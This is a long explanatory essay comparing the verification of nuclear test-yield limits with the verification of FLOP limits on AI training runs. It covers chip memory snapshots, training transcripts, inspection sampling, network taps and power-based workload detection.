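Eleven years later the two governments tried limiting the size of underground tests instead. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 prohibited tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Explosions of that size are easy to detect and identify from abroad. But estimating their yield was "remarkably contentious", according to *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*.

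Verification had little to do with the choice of a 150-kiloton limit. The director of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow, and Kissinger raised the figure after learning overnight that the secretary of defense insisted on at least 150. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits.

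The limit also did not take effect until 1976, which left both sides almost two years to test larger designs. The United States used the time to test warheads with two to seven times the permitted yield.

To estimate a yield, seismologists first average the magnitude of the shock waves recorded at several stations. They then use a formula derived from earlier tests of known size:

M = A + B log q + c

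M is the magnitude, q the yield in kilotons, A and B constants, and c a correction for the rock under the test site. Solving for the yield gives

q = 10^((M − A − c)/B)

A small error in the magnitude or the correction therefore causes a large error in the estimated yield. The United States classified its values of A and B, but if B were 0.75, for example, an error of 0.2 in the magnitude would change the estimated yield by a factor of about 1.8.

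A 1965 American test in Alaska showed how much the correction for local geology matters. Its yield was 80 kilotons, but the formula based on Nevada tests gave 300. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs seismic waves, whereas the rock under Alaska and the Soviet test sites transmits them well. Without a correction, permitted Soviet tests would have looked like violations.

Even with a correction, the US government put the uncertainty of its yield estimates at a factor of two, with 95 per cent confidence. If a state carried out 100 tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about 50 would appear to exceed it, and two or three would appear to exceed 300 kilotons. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* describes critics who concluded from such uncertainty that the treaty was basically unverifiable.

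In reply, van der Vink and Paine point out that the few Soviet tests that seemed too large were within the random scatter expected from a state that kept to the limit. They accuse opponents of a complete test ban of presenting ordinary measurement error as a fatal flaw. Their argument is stronger for the Soviet record as a whole, because estimates for a state that regularly tested at 300 kilotons would cluster around 300, and a handful of tests would reveal the pattern. But the critics were right that seismology could not settle whether a particular test had broken the limit.

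The two governments dealt with the uncertainty in several ways. Since weapon designers can't predict a yield exactly, they agreed not to treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. They also agreed to test only at designated sites and to exchange data on the geology there and the yields of some past tests, so that each side could calibrate its formula. They did not exchange these data until 1988.

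A new protocol in 1990 brought measurements close to the explosion. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, it provided for on-site inspection of tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, and for direct measurement of the shock wave in the rock for those above 50 kilotons. Both thresholds are far below the treaty's 150-kiloton limit, so inspectors would be present even if a test exceeded the limit because its yield was twice what was planned. The treaty entered into force that December, after joint experiments that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits with making ratification possible.

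### What a training run reveals

Verifying a limit on AI training involves the same three tasks as verifying a limit on the yield of nuclear tests. The verifier has to detect a large computation, identify it as training and estimate its size.

A training run lasts far longer than an explosion. DeepSeek reported that pre-training V3, its December 2024 model, took 2.66 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, which works out to 54 days. The data centre draws power and gives off heat throughout such a run, so a satellite or a grid operator may be able to detect that a known site is busy.

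But a training run sends no distinctive signal across borders, and from outside it looks much like the lawful use of a finished model. Test-ban verifiers have a similar problem with earthquakes, which can be mistaken for nuclear tests, but earthquakes are brief, while a large data centre is busy most of the time. A verifier who treated every busy cluster as an unidentified event would need far more than seven inspections a year.

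Scher and Thiergart doubt that a verifier could reliably classify a computation by its power consumption and similar measures if a government were trying to disguise it. They think it might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then record the measurements that known types of work produce. Seismologists likewise needed the yields of past Soviet tests to calibrate their measurements.

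A training run's size is also hard for an outsider to estimate, because it depends on the chips' utilization, which the outsider cannot see. Suppose a verifier knows that the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example was busy for 29 days. At 30 per cent utilization it would have done 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 50 per cent, 1.25 × 10²⁶. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, the verifier cannot tell whether the operator broke it, even if it knows the work was training.

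The total also depends on how an agreement counts operations. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer could make a run look smaller by choosing a favourable number format. Scher and colleagues would count either the actual operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher.

A developer crosses a FLOP limit at one moment in an otherwise lawful computation. The 100,000-chip cluster would pass 10²⁴ FLOP after about seven hours, and the chips would do the same kind of work in the eighth hour as in the sixth. An inspector who arrived in the eighth hour could not tell that the run was now too large without a record of the first seven hours. A yield limit is similar because a 160-kiloton test looks much like a 140-kiloton one.

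A verifier of training runs has two advantages over a verifier of nuclear tests. A developer can count the operations in its own training run and stop before the limit, so a treaty would have little need to tolerate accidental breaches. A developer can also pause a training run at any time, which is impossible with a nuclear explosion.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty cites the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent. Before starting a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a party would have to hand over the training code, give access to the data and estimate the run's total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying capabilities. A party that discovered a run above 10²⁴ FLOP would have to stop it.

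Daley considers a weaker agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance without limiting their size. Each would gain some warning of what the other was building. The agreement would still need tamper-evident records of how chips were used. Inspectors would also need access when the records raised doubts, and that access could expose secrets. Daley also concedes that a country expecting a lasting advantage from a lead in AI would have little reason to give its rival any warning.

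### Where a run begins and ends

A training run is harder to delimit than a nuclear explosion because developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a very large collection of text and other data. Post-training then adapts the model using methods such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, selected set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores.

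Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimizes a model's parameters, which covers all of these stages. Their general ban applies above 10²⁴ FLOP, but they set a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training runs.

Post-training used to be a small part of training computation, but its share has grown. DeepSeek reported using 147,000 chip-hours for the reinforcement learning and related work that turned V3's base model into the reasoning model R1, about 5 per cent of the 2.79 million used to train V3. In July 2025 xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", and in December DeepSeek reported spending more than 10 per cent of the pre-training cost on the post-training of V3.2. If Grok 4's two training stages used about equal computation, an agreement that counted only pre-training would miss about half of the total.

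Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to distinguish training a model from using it. A developer may spend most of the computation on having the model attempt tasks, and much less on adjusting its weights. The attempts can run on separate chips elsewhere. Prime Intellect, an American company, trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025, with contributors around the world generating the attempts. A verifier who looked only at the contributors' machines would have seen a model in ordinary use. An agreement therefore has to state whether the attempts count towards the total computation. Scher and colleagues' definition includes reinforcement learning, which suggests that they do.

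A similar question arises when one model writes training data for another. The draft treaty lists data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, but its definition of a training run doesn't clearly include the computation used to generate the data.

Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many have public weights, so a treaty could not stop people from using them. The draft treaty instead counts any further training of a model that predates it as post-training, which is limited to 10²³ FLOP. The limit on nuclear test yields that took effect in 1976 had a similar problem, since it did not take away what the parties had already learned from larger tests. A long delay between signing an AI agreement and applying it would give developers a reason to finish their largest runs first.

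In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates constantly and need very fast connections. Developers have found ways to exchange updates less often, so a run can be spread over distant sites with slower links. In late 2024 Prime Intellect finished training a 10-billion-parameter model on machines on three continents, using a trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is well below the size the draft treaty bans, but six times the size at which a run needs approval.

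Scher and Thiergart expect that developers with nothing to hide would still use a few large sites, but that a government hiding a large run would probably spread it out. The draft treaty treats chips in different places as one cluster if they have fast enough connections or work on the same task.

Seismic stations can trace an explosion to one place, and usually to one country. A distributed training run may be spread across several countries, each able to see only its own share. Daley notes that even an agreement between only the United States and China would depend on the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services. To add up the run's total computation, inspectors would need each site to report which run it was contributing to.

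A developer can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. This takes more computation but leaves the weights unchanged, so it is not training under the draft's definition. If an agreement limited only training, a party with many chips could still improve its results this way. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training but accept that future agreements may have to focus on post-training or inference instead.

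### Limits per run, per lineage or per period

An agreement could apply a FLOP limit to each training run, to a model's lineage (the series of training runs that led to its current weights), or to all the computation a party does within a given period. The table shows how a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would apply to three invented cases, leaving aside the draft treaty's lower limit for post-training.

| Limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on | One model: runs of 6 × 10²³ and 3 × 10²³ in the first year, 3 × 10²³ in the second | Five unrelated models of 3 × 10²³ each in one year | One model trained with 5 × 10²³, then 3 × 10²⁴ spent on using it in the same year |
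|---|---|---|---|
| Each run | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Each lineage | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| All training in a year | Allowed | Prohibited | Allowed |
| All computation in a year | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A limit per run is the simplest to write, but a developer can divide one long run into several shorter ones. The draft treaty makes this difficult above 10²² FLOP, because inspectors could refuse to approve the next run in a series. Runs below that size need not be reported, so a developer could train the same weights in a hundred successive runs of just under 10²² FLOP, for a total of almost 10²⁴. But on the 16 H100s that the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored, the series would take about two years, so the limit on chips partly makes up for the weakness in the limit on runs.

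Negotiators dealt with a similar problem in 1976, when they agreed on rules for nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation. No single explosion could exceed 150 kilotons, but a group of explosions set off together could total 1,500. The treaty text, reproduced by the National Academies, allowed a group to exceed 150 kilotons only if the other side could identify each explosion and determine its yield. An AI agreement could similarly count simultaneous or successive training runs as one unless the developer can show that they are separate.

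A limit per lineage counts all the training behind a set of weights, so a developer cannot evade it by splitting up a run. It also comes closest to what an agreement is meant to restrict, since each stage of training builds on abilities from earlier stages. But inspectors would need the model's whole training history, because they could not determine the total FLOP from the finished weights. A developer who builds on somebody else's published model might not know that history either. Tracing the weights also misses abilities passed on through data. A small model trained on a large model's answers contains none of the large model's weights, so the agreement would have to specify how much of the large model's training to count.

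A limit per period avoids the need to decide where a run begins and ends. The United States set such limits on its own nuclear tests. President Bush restricted them to six a year in July 1992, and Congress soon replaced this with a moratorium, after which it allowed no more than 15 tests until the end of 1996. An annual limit on training would stop a developer from producing many models just below the threshold, but not from using several years' allowance on one model. A developer that used 9 × 10²³ FLOP a year to train the same weights would reach 2.7 × 10²⁴ in three years.

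If the annual limit covered all computation, the verifier would no longer have to distinguish training from use, and could check the limit largely by counting chips and hours. But a thousand H100s working at half their 8-bit speed would reach a limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than 12 days, and would have to stand idle for the rest of the year. A much higher limit would leave enough computation for ordinary use, but also enough for a prohibited run.

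The most workable arrangement is probably a lineage limit for models and a small annual allowance for computation that the operator cannot account for. The allowance would have to be much smaller than a prohibited run, so that no such run could be hidden within it. Both would require operators to keep records while the chips are running, because no monitoring station abroad can record a training run.

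## Turning a training run into a lasting record

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) introduced the idea that inspectors could check a training run after it has ended. In this design, AI chips save samples of their memory at random moments, developers keep enough data to explain every sample, and inspectors examine a small share of the chips. Even a run of a few hours would leave evidence that inspectors could find weeks later.

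### Snapshots of a chip's memory

The weights of a large model do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them into pieces called shards and load one onto each chip. Every training step changes the shards, so the contents of a chip's memory depend on all the training that came before.

Shavit would alter the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, to interrupt the chip at random moments, on average once every ten days in the paper's example. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew it could load harmless weights just beforehand. At each interruption, the firmware copies the shard to the operator's own storage and calculates a hash of it, a short string of digits that serves as its fingerprint. Anyone with the shard can recalculate the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the weights or, in practice, construct a different shard with the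 same hash. The firmware then stores the hash in a part of the chip that only the firmware can write to, or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.

These weight snapshots make short runs much easier to detect. In the earlier example, a cluster of 100,000 chips did 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. An inspector visiting at a random time of year would have had less than a 0.1 per cent chance of arriving during the run. With one snapshot per chip every ten days, the run would leave snapshots on about 2,900 chips. Inspectors who later examined 80 of the cluster's chips at random would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of those snapshots.

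Finishing sooner on more chips doesn't help the developer avoid detection, because the total chip time, and so the expected number of snapshots, stays the same. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent.

Snapshots slow training down. The chips in a run work in step, so when one pauses, the others may have to wait. A cluster of 100,000 chips would take 10,000 snapshots a day. If each snapshot stopped the whole cluster for a tenth of a second, training would lose about 1 per cent of its time. If each took a full second, it would lose about 12 per cent. The firmware could take snapshots a tenth as often, but then the share of chips that take one in a given month would fall from 95 per cent to 26 per cent, so inspectors would have to examine 3.7 times as many chips.

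### The training transcript

An inspector can learn almost nothing from a single shard, so the developer has to supply a training transcript that accounts for the shard on the chip. The transcript consists of the run's settings, the training data in the order it was used, and a series of checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved during training.

Repeating the whole run to check the transcript would take as much compute as the original. Shavit adapts a less compute-intensive method from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way to prove who had trained a model. Inspectors pick a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, they load the earlier checkpoint, train on the data listed for that segment, and check whether the result is close to the later checkpoint. If a fraction g of the segments is false and inspectors rerun k of them at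 random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − g)ᵏ, the same formula as in the search for missing chips in a register.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) found that this formula roughly matched measurements on small neural networks. Inspectors need to rerun 22 segments for a 90 per cent chance of catching a false transcript if one segment in ten is false, and 230 if one in a hundred is. *OVIG* (2026), which also reruns selected intervals, divides a run into stretches of equal length. If the developer saves checkpoints less often, there are fewer to store, but each stretch takes more computing to repeat.

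A developer could also write a transcript in which every segment is genuine but the starting point is false, for example by presenting half-trained weights as the random numbers that training starts from. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from numbers that a known generator produces from a short seed, so inspectors can reproduce them. The same rule stops a developer from reporting one long run as several short ones. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model instead, so its transcript would have to cite the original run's transcript, as a limit per lineage requires anyway.

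The developer could also log a hash of the settings and data before training starts. Nobody knows at that point which weights the snapshots will capture, so it would be very hard to prepare a false transcript that fits them. It isn't clear how to extend this to reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated during training.

Treaty verification is harder than proof-of-learning because a government hiding a violation has the real training transcript and might pay for a second run to disguise the first. By contrast, a thief who falsely claims to have trained a model has never seen the transcript and wants to spend less than the training cost. Researchers had found ways to fool proof-of-learning by 2023, and Shavit warned that efficient methods strong enough for a treaty might be a long way off. However, the developer has to commit to a transcript without knowing how inspectors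 will test it, and inspectors could keep some of their tests secret.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed such a test soon afterwards in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, using the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. If a developer says that a model trained on certain texts between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint should predict them noticeably better than comparable texts. Inspectors can test a sample of the data this way without retraining anything. In experiments on GPT-2 and on Pythia models of up to a billion parameters, checks of this kind added as little as 1.3 per cent to the original computation. Combined with rules on seeds and data order, they covered all the attacks then known. Choi and colleagues don't claim that the tests are provably robust, and expect any method that uses little computation to miss a transcript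 that is wrong about only a few texts. That would be a serious weakness for a ban on particular training data, but less so for a limit on total FLOP, since a developer has to falsify a large part of the transcript to hide a large amount of training.

Developers would not want to show rivals their data and weights, so Shavit proposes a small cluster that both parties trust, with no connection to the outside world. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript, and later loads the real files onto the trusted cluster. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, reruns the chosen segments, tests whether the run obeyed the rules, and reports only whether it passed.

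### How many chips to inspect

A government with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its security features, so the verifier can't rely on the firmware to report hashes online, and inspectors need to examine chips in person. Most attacks of this kind damage the chip, so inspectors would look for damage, compare the serial number with the register, and read the stored hashes. An operator that didn't want foreign inspectors in its data centre could send the servers selected for inspection to a neutral site.

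Shavit's Equation 1 gives the number of chips that inspectors have to examine in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] · Tₘ/T

- **s** is the number of chips to inspect per monitoring period.
- **p** is the desired chance of finding at least one incriminating chip.
- **H** is the threshold in FLOP.
- **a** is the FLOP one chip can do in a day.
- **T** is the time in days that the developer takes to do H FLOP.
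- **C** is the number of chips the prover owns.
- **f** is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
- **Tₘ** is the length of a monitoring period in days, and so the longest delay between the end of a run and its discovery.

The developer needs at least H/(aT) chips to do H FLOP in T days. Dividing this number by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The expression 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ) is the chance that a chip took at least one snapshot during a monitoring period. Multiplying these two probabilities gives the chance that one inspection finds evidence. The rest of the formula gives the number of inspections needed and divides them among the T/Tₘ periods of the run.

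The guarantee covers only runs of at least 2H. A snapshot from the first H FLOP does not prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. A run that goes just past H is a violation, but almost none of its snapshots will come from after the threshold. In a run of 2H, every snapshot from the second half shows a model over the limit. To be sure of catching runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, a verifier therefore has to set H at 5 × 10²⁴, which doubles the number of inspections.

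One of Shavit's examples is a hypothetical model with 280 billion parameters, which would take 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or 115,000 days of work for one H100. The prover owns 100,000 chips, T is 365 days, Tₘ is 30 days, f is 0.1 and p is 0.9. About 314 chips, or 0.31 per cent of the total, could do the training in a year. Multiplying that share by the 95 per cent chance of a snapshot gives a 0.30 per cent chance of finding one per inspection, so inspectors need about 770 inspections a year, or 63 a month. The caption of Shavit's table calls the 30 days T, but the published figure of 771 follows only if they are Tₘ. The error makes little difference, since a run that took 30 days would require 758 inspections a year.

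Several companies could each contribute a few chips to a prohibited run, and inspectors who looked at only one company would probably miss it. An international verifier would therefore have to treat all the world's chips as one pool. For a pool of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that catching the same model would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, that requires 232 inspectors, while the IAEA had 280 in 2021.

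### The same calculation with current numbers

Shavit assumed a stock equal to 30 million H100s. The world's stock has probably passed that already, since the estimates discussed earlier range from 34 to 44 million H100 equivalents in mid-2026. The table uses 40 million and keeps Shavit's other assumptions.

| Smallest run the guarantee covers (2H) | Inspections a year | Inspectors, at 1,000 chips each |
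|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.1 million | 6,100 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 610,000 | 610 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 61,000 | 61 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 6,100 | 6 |

Six inspectors could cover training runs as large as today's biggest. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times estimate of nearly 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra. Enforcing the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would take more than twenty times as many inspectors as the IAEA had. The gap is likely to widen, because the number of inspections needed for a fixed limit rises in proportion to the world's computing capacity. Frontier training runs have grown even faster than capacity, by a factor of roughly five a year, so an inspectorate that supervised only the largest runs could stay small.

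These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Shavit assumes that chips always work at full speed. At 40 per cent utilization, a run takes 2.5 times as much chip time and leaves 2.5 times as many snapshots, so inspectors need to make only 40 per cent as many inspections. Training with 8-bit numbers could cancel most of that reduction.

Checking one company takes far less work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. About 260 inspections a year would be enough to catch a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on those chips. But OpenAI mostly rents its chips from cloud companies, so the owner of an inspected chip would often have to get the transcript from a customer.

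In the earlier example, governments had to detect a 29-day run by day 59. The 30-day monitoring period would only just meet that deadline, and it leaves no time to rerun parts of the training. Shavit suggests setting H at a fraction of the real limit and inspecting continually, so that inspectors can find a run before it is complete.

### Firmware, and chips that don't run it

This method works only if the firmware takes snapshots as designed. The chip therefore has to reject any firmware that its maker has not signed, as well as older versions without the logging function. Shavit points out that Nvidia has already used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. But a government, unlike the buyers of those cards, might have control over the chipmaker. It could press a domestic manufacturer to sign firmware with a hidden way to switch off the logging. Publishing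 the designs of the security components would let other countries look for such flaws.

Baker and colleagues think features built into the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method they examine. But they say that severe security problems remain, including untrusted suppliers, and that insecure chips may need to be replaced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a cluster's data traffic from outside, so that verification doesn't depend on the chip.

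The method also needs a complete chip register. Even registered chips may go unlogged, because AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and in 2023 Shavit knew of no simple way for firmware to tell these from AI training. Until somebody finds one, some chips would have to be exempt. Exempting 1 per cent of 40 million H100 equivalents would leave 400,000 unmonitored, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a week. The plan is to start with chips whose owners agree to monitoring and press those owners to add more. This might suit a first agreement between companies but would leave a large gap in a treaty between rivals.

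### Repeating a computation exactly

Inspectors who rerun a segment of training need to know how closely the result should match the original. On ordinary systems the match isn't exact, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. A machine that keeps three digits calculates 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it works from the left, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip and on how the developer divides the work. The differences accumulate over many steps, so inspectors have to accept approximate matches, and a forger can exploit that tolerance to some extent.

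Developers have their own reasons to want repeatable training, such as tracing faults. *DASH* (2026) describes repeatability as increasingly standard in industry, although it can cut the speed of the step that passes errors back through the model's attention mechanism by up to 37.9 per cent. The slowdown for training as a whole can be much smaller. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists one Nvidia system that makes runs repeatable and adds 2 per cent to their running time. That system guarantees the same result only if the cluster's layout stays the same. A treaty's trusted cluster would be far smaller than the original, so it would need arithmetic that gives identical results however many chips share the work.

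Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, achieved this for a complete training run. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model for four weeks on 48 H100s and published a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on a single machine, even one with a different make of chip, and should get exactly the same numbers, so an inspector would no longer have to decide whether a small discrepancy was innocent. But the run was five to seven times slower than ordinary training, which would stretch the 29-day example to at least five months. It also used only about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP (estimated at six operations per parameter per token), less than half the amount at which the draft treaty would require approval.

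The extra computing time needed to make training reproducible is already falling. Rhyner and colleagues' method gives identical results on AMD and Nvidia chips and across different cluster layouts, and took between 12 and 61 per cent more time in their larger tests. It avoids most of the extra work by checking when the chip's normal arithmetic is already exact and redoing only the rest. Their comparison between the two makes of chip covered 200 steps of training on a model with 8 billion parameters, so nobody has yet shown that the method works over a frontier run.

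Reinforcement learning used to be especially hard to repeat, because one program generates the model's attempts and another trains on them, often with slightly different arithmetic. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports a run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model in which the two programs' results matched exactly. Inspectors could repeat such a run, but the developer still couldn't commit to the training data in advance, because the model generates it during the run.

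### How long to keep the records

At 32 bytes each, a year of snapshot hashes from 40 million chips would take up about 47 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The data behind the hashes are much larger, but storing them is still cheap compared with the computing. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping users' prompts to finished models would add about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of processing them. Checkpoints are bulkier. A developer that saved 10 terabytes every hour of the 29-day run would accumulate about 7,000 terabytes. At the prices Baker and colleagues use, the drives would cost around $300,000, or 0.2 per cent of the $139 million cost of renting the chips.

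Privacy is the greater difficulty. Prompts can contain medical records or classified information, and some AI companies let customers choose to have nothing stored. Inspectors might still need those prompts to confirm that a cluster was serving users when its owner said it was. Baker and colleagues suggest letting large customers keep their own logs, exempting small customers, encrypting the data and storing it in the customer's country. They also suggest keeping the data only briefly, perhaps for days, especially when checks have found nothing suspicious.

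A short retention period can undo much of what the snapshots achieve. If the developer of the seven-hour run deletes everything after a week, the detection window is 7.3 days, and inspections every 30 days have a 24 per cent chance of falling within it. The hash would still be on the chip after the deletion, but nobody could establish what it was a hash of. Equation 1 assumes that records survive for at least the monitoring period, so the figure of 770 inspections holds only if developers keep them for 30 days or more.

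The legal rule on how long developers must keep transcripts matters as much as the storage. A missing transcript is itself a violation if the treaty requires developers to keep transcripts for a year, but if they may delete them after a week, a transcript missing on the eighth day is not evidence of wrongdoing.

Inspectors could instead choose what to keep before the rest is deleted. In Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, the developer publishes one combined hash of all the checkpoints from each pass through the training data. A random number that the developer cannot predict then determines which segments inspectors will check. The developer keeps those and deletes the others, which cut storage to between a fifth and a seventeenth in tests on networks with up to 500,000 parameters, tiny by current standards. Deleting segments early also weakens the check, because the formula for catching false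 segments assumes that the developer commits the whole run before learning which segments will be checked. If inspectors have a fixed number of checks and use most of them early, the developer knows that the rest of the run is safer to falsify.

Baker and colleagues describe a similar option for users' prompts, in which the verifier picks from a list of hashes without seeing the data. With either method, storing the data for a few days is enough only if the verifier receives the hashes and makes its choice within those days. Monthly visits are too infrequent for that, so the data centre would have to report hashes while the chips are running.

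## Continuous monitoring inside data centres

A data centre that reports hashes while its chips are running needs equipment that never stops recording, but nobody has to examine the records as they arrive. American inspectors at Votkinsk watched the factory gate in person around the clock. An IAEA surveillance camera also records continuously, but inspectors may not look at its pictures until weeks later. Most designs for AI verification resemble the camera, in that machines record continuously and people or audit computers examine a small sample afterwards.

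Gaps in the record are a bigger problem than delays in reading it, because an inspector who reads the records a week late can still find a prohibited run in them, but cannot recover hours that nobody recorded. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples does about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP an hour. A recorder that works 99.9 per cent of the time is off for almost nine hours a year, long enough for the cluster to pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the recorder would have to be off for 29 days, so ordinary faults and repairs would matter much less.

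### From the network cable to the audit room

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that operators could add to existing data centres. Cankaya assumes the hardest case, in which prover and verifier are rival states with excellent hackers, each working with all of its domestic companies. He wants the system to be ready in weeks or months and to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent.

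The main obstacle is that rival states have no chip they both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without altering the layout. Nuclear arms-control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would accept, and succeeded only with very simple devices. Cankaya therefore proposes that each side use its own computers, connected by optical parts that contain no electronics. A fibre splitter, which sends the same light down two cables, can be as simple as two fused strands of glass, and inspectors can check it under a microscope.

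The system works as follows:

1. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, sits on every link between a group of servers and the outside world. Users' requests, the model's answers and file transfers all pass through it.
2. The tap calculates hashes of the traffic and sends the verifier only those. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving.
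3. The operator stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
5. The operator loads those data into a sealed audit environment inside the data centre, along with whatever is needed to repeat the computation. The prover, the verifier and a third party each have a small cluster there. All three clusters check the data against the hashes and the manifest, rerun the computation and test whether it obeyed the rules.
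6. The clusters compare their verdicts, and a short result leaves the room only if they agree.

An operator that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, or the clusters disagree, the parties have to investigate, because the cause could be cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cankaya wants them to agree in advance on how to investigate. Otherwise a violator could pass off cheating as a malfunction, and false alarms could destroy the agreement.

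Rerunning a large model requires fast chips, which the verifier may not trust. A small trusted computer can give such a chip the inputs but withhold the answer that the operator claimed. A rigged chip then cannot copy that answer and can pass the check only by doing the calculation correctly.

*If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of the design, gives a rule of thumb for the number of checks. If n random checks all pass, the verifier can be 95 per cent sure that less than 3/n of the traffic breaks the rules. With ten thousand checks, that limit is 0.03 per cent, however large the data centre is.

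But the sample can include only traffic that crossed a tap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* acknowledges that taps at the boundary make it hard to get the results of secret work out but do not directly prevent the work. An operator could train a model inside the boundary and carry it out on a disk, so somebody has to monitor who enters and which devices they touch. The operator could also try to send data by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks filters and jamming could keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second, too slow to smuggle out a large model.

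Training is harder to audit than the use of a finished model. A group of a few hundred chips can answer users' requests without exchanging much data with the rest of the site, so a tap around the group is enough, and auditors can recompute one answer at a time. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, so the taps must either surround the whole cluster or sit on its internal links. Baker and colleagues estimate that a tap on an internal link would fill a one-terabyte disk in 0.1 to 10 seconds. Such a tap could keep only random samples. *If you can't trust then verify* speculates that the methods for spreading a run over distant sites could help, because auditors could repeat the work of just one group of computers.

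### Power meters, cameras and seals

A chip's power use provides evidence that does not depend on network traffic. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a probe to a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. From these, their classifier could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Training was especially recognizable when the chip updated the model's weights.

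A classifier with 97 per cent accuracy would still mislabel about 3,000 of 100,000 chips in each round of readings. Repeated readings would help if the errors were random, but not if a particular kind of lawful work always looked like training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also uses measurements of an H200, but it tests more narrowly whether the current matches the work the operator declared.

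A single meter for the whole site would be far cheaper than one for each chip. Training repeats the same step many times, so its power use has a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. The paper's tests used simulated data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that chips already report about themselves, and tests its classifier against operators who try to deceive it. This avoids installing sensors, but a verifier would have to trust the readings from the prover's chips.

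All these methods work only if training looks different from use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to tell apart as they grow more alike, which is already happening in reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues consider this distinction too coarse for an agreement that bans only certain kinds of training.

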